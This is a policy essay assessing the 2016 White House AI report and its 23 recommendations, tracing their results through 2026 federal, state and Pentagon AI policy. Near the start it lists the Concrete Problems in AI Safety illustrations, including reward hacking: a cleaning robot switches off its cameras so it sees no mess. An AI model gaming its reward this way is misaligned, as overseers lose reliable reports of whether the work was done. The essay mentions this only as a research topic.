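### Where the argument has held up

The council was right that work on present problems could help with future ones. It quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, and Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety. The paper uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

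- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: it has to decide which objects are rubbish without constantly asking their owners.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean factory floors, and does something dangerous in an office.

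None of these five problems requires superintelligence, but most would be worse in a more capable system. Because of their long-term importance, Bostrom included two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, in the list he sent to the government. The Google offshoot X had a more practical interest and, in a response that MIRI included in its selection, called all five the right challenges to keep in mind when building better and safer products. People with very different worries could therefore support the same research, much as the council hoped.

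Narayanan and Kapoor defend a similar approach today. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out. These include research on risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes superintelligence seriously, disputes much of their picture of AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. People on either side could still support most of the no-regret policies.

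However, the essay also describes policies on which the two sides should disagree. Encouraging competition and the open release of models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Licences for building powerful models appeal to people who fear superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they would concentrate power and weaken other defences. The council's word "almost" allowed for such cases, few of which were urgent in 2016, though they are now a large part of the debate.

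### Review of models before release

In spring 2026 the White House considered "a formal government review process" for new AI models before their release, according to press reports collected in The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot*. One reason was that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed national security officials. President Trump withdrew an early version of the executive order amid concerns that it could make the US less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

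The order Trump signed on 2 June told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and to use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stressed that this is voluntary. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it amounted to licensing in practice.

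This counts against the council less than it might seem to, because officials were worried about hacking, a present danger of the kind the council wanted governments to tackle first. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still want the government to test a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

The argument would be harder to reconcile with a rule aimed at the feedback loop that Good described and Felten doubted. An example would be a law that made developers wait a couple of months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

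The wait would delay useful systems for a fairly small benefit if Felten is right, but it could be very valuable if Good is right, because it would allow time to examine a new model before it speeds up the next one. The best policy therefore depends on whether the fears are justified, although the council said it would be almost the same either way.

The council could fairly defend its 2016 advice by saying that it covered only the near to medium term, since even Bostrom and MIRI opposed broad regulation then. But it never said how officials would know when that period was over. The milestones were supposed to help, but they have been a poor guide. Transfer learning and the merging of methods have both arrived, and researchers still disagree about how fast AI will progress.

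## The 23 recommendations: reception and results

The National Science and Technology Council put its practical advice into 23 numbered recommendations, which fall into six groups.

| Group | No. | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit and government use | 1 | Public and private institutions | Examine how they can use AI responsibly to benefit society |
| | 2 | Federal agencies | Prioritise open training data and open data standards |
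| | 3 | Federal government | Explore ways to help key agencies use AI, such as research bodies modelled on DARPA |
| | 4 | NSTC subcommittee | Develop a community of practice for the government's AI practitioners |
| Regulation and transport | 5 | Agencies | Draw on senior technical experts when regulating products that use AI |
| | 6 | Agencies | Use hiring powers and staff exchanges to bring in more varied views of the technology |
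| | 7 | Department of Transportation | Work with industry and researchers on sharing more data |
| | 8 | US government | Invest in automated air traffic management for piloted and autonomous aircraft |
| | 9 | Department of Transportation | Keep developing its rules for automated vehicles and drones |
| Monitoring AI progress | 10 | NSTC subcommittee | Monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones |
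| | 11 | US government | Monitor AI in other countries |
| | 12 | Industry | Keep the government informed of progress, including milestones likely to come soon |
| Research, workforce and jobs | 13 | Federal government | Prioritise basic and long-term AI research |
| | 14 | NSTC bodies for AI, computing research and education | Start a study of the AI workforce |
| | 15 | Executive Office of the President | Publish a report on AI and jobs by the end of 2016 |
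| Fairness and safety | 16 | Agencies using AI in important decisions about people | Take extra care that the systems are effective and fair |
| | 17 | Agencies funding such systems in states and cities | Review grant terms to ensure transparency and evidence of fairness |
| | 18 | Schools and universities | Teach ethics, security, privacy and safety in AI and computing courses |
| | 19 | AI and safety professionals | Work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering |
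| International relations and security | 20 | US government | Develop a strategy for international engagement on AI |
| | 21 | US government | Deepen research cooperation with foreign governments, industry and academia |
| | 22 | Agencies | Plan for the effects of AI on cybersecurity, and of cybersecurity on AI |
| | 23 | US government | Complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |

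Only the recommendation for a jobs report had a deadline. Thirteen of the 23 (1, 3, 4, 7, 10–12, 14, 15 and 19–22) are to study, monitor, coordinate or consider something. An agency could often carry these out by holding meetings. Four (1, 12, 18 and 19) are addressed wholly or partly to people outside the federal government. The council had a hundred days left before a new president took office, which may explain some of this caution.

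The loose wording also makes success hard to judge. For example, the council wanted "a steady increase" in research spending, so almost any rise would count. Only a few recommendations call for a product that someone could later look for, such as the workforce study, the jobs report, the international strategy and the weapons policy.

### Reception

Press coverage focused on research and light regulation. FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI* led with long-term research and the weapons policy. It also quoted Obama's view that government should add "a relatively light touch" early in a technology's life and get more involved as it matures. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* highlighted the research funding, the advice against broad regulation and the idea of new bodies like DARPA.

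In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the White House report with two others from 2016, by committees of the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons. They praised the American report for its attention to diversity in the AI workforce and for drawing on public workshops. But they found that none of the three had a long-term political vision, and thought the White House had left too much of the job of defining good AI to companies.

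The European draft was more interventionist. It proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, an EU-wide register of smart robots, and possibly compulsory insurance. It also proposed that companies disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by automating. However, it treated AI only as a component of robots, so it would not have covered a program that scores defendants or screens job applicants.

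The complaint about vision is hard to act on, and Cath and colleagues conceded that these reports may not have been meant to provide a vision. Their narrower criticisms are stronger. The council relied heavily on transparency to deal with unfairness but recommended few ways to achieve transparency. In recommendation 17, it wanted grant-funded systems to produce results in a "sufficiently transparent fashion", but it never explained how much transparency was sufficient or who would decide whether a data set was biased. Cath and colleagues also worried that ethics training could let governments pass responsibility to companies and citizens, though the council had accepted that training was not enough without technical tools.

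On autonomous weapons, the council said that all weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, including the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at military targets, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Cath and colleagues found this unsatisfactory and wanted the government to explain how such weapons fitted into its view of future war. Their criticism was reasonable, because both principles concern whom an attack harms and how much. Even if a machine could satisfy both, there would still be the question of whether a person ought to have made the decision.

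### Continuity under the first Trump administration

Cath and colleagues doubted that the recommendations would survive the change of president. They saw little attention to AI in the new administration and few staff to carry the work forward, and feared that the research strategy would "remain only aspirational".

The research plan published alongside the report fared better than pessimists had expected. In June 2019 the Trump administration reissued it, keeping all seven strategies and adding an eighth, on partnerships with private companies. Thierer (2020), a researcher at George Mason University's free-market Mercatus Center, argued that on AI the administration "simply picked up where the Obama White House had left off".

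He meant that both administrations preferred "soft law", such as guidance, workshops and voluntary standards, to binding rules. For example, Obama's Department of Transportation considered requiring companies to get approval before selling automated vehicles, but took no formal action. Under Trump, the department kept issuing guidance, reaching version 4.0 in January 2020.

Thierer did see some differences. Trump's officials put more emphasis on letting companies innovate without asking permission and focused research money more tightly on AI. Their November 2020 guidance warned agencies against holding AI to an "impossibly high standard", according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections*.

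In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues also concluded that Trump had continued the approach of 2016, although they considered it ethically problematic. They and Thierer have very different sympathies, so their agreement is good evidence of real continuity.

It is much weaker evidence that the report caused the Trump administration's light-touch approach. Thierer traced that approach to the Clinton administration's 1997 policy on electronic commerce, so Trump's officials might well have adopted it without the report. The clearest carryover is the research plan, which was not one of the 23 recommendations.

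### The jobs report (15): done

The White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December 2016, eleven days before the deadline. The Executive Office of the President cited the October recommendation when it announced the report. That recommendation was the easiest of the 23 to carry out because the administration had addressed it to itself. Holdren and Smith had already promised the jobs report in their covering letter.

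### Research funding (13): partly done

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, and early estimates for 2016 were $1.2 billion. The council argued for more spending because basic research benefits everyone while the company doing it pays all the costs, so companies do too little. It cited economic studies suggesting that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth. The council did not set a target, but if the same were true of federal AI research, the best level for 2015 would have been $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion.

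The Trump administration committed to doubling non-defence AI research funding in the 2021 fiscal year, according to Roberts and colleagues. In August 2020 it also announced $1 billion for twelve research hubs in AI and quantum computing. These sums are hard to compare with the 2015 figure, which included unclassified military research and left out quantum computing.

AI funding was clearly rising, but the council had emphasized basic research. When the administration proposed doubling AI spending in 2020, it also announced cuts to basic research at the National Science Foundation and several other agencies, as Thierer noted. Moving money from general science to AI only partly satisfies the recommendation, especially since many ideas in AI come from other fields.

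### A DARPA for education (3): not done

The council wanted other agencies to consider creating bodies like DARPA, which funds risky research that could have very large benefits. Its example was ARPA-ED, a Department of Education proposal. ARPA-ED would have supported research on whether AI and other technologies could significantly improve students' learning.

It appears to have remained a proposal. Read literally, the recommendation may still count as fulfilled, because the council asked agencies only to "explore the potential to create" such bodies, and the Department of Education had done that before the report came out.

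### Agencies' own use of AI (16): partly done

The council wanted federal agencies that use AI to help make important decisions about people to have evidence that the systems were effective and fair. For several years, agencies had few specific obligations to have such evidence. Roberts and colleagues described a 2021 accountability framework from the government's audit office as promising, but agencies were free to ignore it.

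After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the White House budget office issued firmer requirements for agencies to manage the risks of their own AI systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the budget office's replacement guidance that April still required testing and impact assessments for systems with major effects on people's rights or safety.

Biden's guidance generally did not extend to federal grants, the subject of recommendation 17. This gap is significant because the report's discussion of fairness opened with a tool for scoring defendants, and state and local courts, not federal agencies, handle most criminal cases.

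National security agencies have separate rules. In June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden memorandum that emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gave agencies little information on how to protect those rights. NSPM-11 does require AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those requirements concern whether a system works more than whether it is fair.

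### Monitoring and disclosure (10–12): partly done

In 2016 officials could follow progress in AI fairly easily, because academics and companies did most of the basic research and regularly published it. The council warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder and could increase public concern.

The report's warning about secrecy proved correct. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition as one reason.

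The council recommended that industry voluntarily keep the government informed. A company that hides its methods from competitors might still describe them to officials in confidence, but it has little reason to disclose anything that could lead to regulation.

At Biden's urging, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised in July 2023 to share information about managing AI risks with governments and others. Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending this federal requirement.

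AI companies continued to give the federal government voluntary access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology examine major new models before and after release, and by June 2026 Google and Microsoft also had agreements for federal review. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

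The early-access scheme in the executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), states that nothing in its section on new models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers.

The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. The council had worried about secretive companies, but the order's tests are classified, so the public remains uninformed even when companies cooperate.

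The government has used compulsion as well as goodwill. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers will presumably take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer information in future.

Three states have passed disclosure laws for developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the laws' main terms, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

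| State | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such laws may face federal opposition, because in December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge conflicting state AI laws in court and attach conditions to some federal funding.

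Even if the state laws survive, they serve a different purpose from the council's, which was to keep officials informed about general progress and milestones likely to come soon. Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Early access to models is closer to what the council wanted, but it covers systems that are nearly finished.

### Autonomous weapons (23): not done

The Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons in 2016. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force on its own, both before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive did not ban or encourage such weapons.

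The council wanted a single policy on autonomous weapons for the whole government. Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, said that summer that the US could lead the world in establishing a code of conduct, and that arms control might have to take some capabilities "off the table", FedScoop reported.

The Pentagon reissued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023, but it applies only to Department of Defense organisations. It does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which had a representative on the subcommittee that drafted the 2016 report. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the Pentagon directive when it sets out US policy on these weapons.

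NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision before. One purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat.

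In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to soldiers and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would be a clear departure from 2016, when the council defended the directive partly because it required rigorous tests.

A revision could also improve the policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argued for tighter definitions. Some weapons can now operate with full autonomy, but the military classes them as semi-autonomous because its doctrine keeps a person involved. If commanders changed the doctrine, the same weapon would become fully autonomous with no change to its hardware.

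Outsiders would have trouble checking how well any version of the directive works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as disclosing little about how it applies the directive.

The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). NSPM-11 now requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This makes it harder for companies to impose limits by contract, so limits depend more on a directive that the Pentagon can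 rewrite itself.
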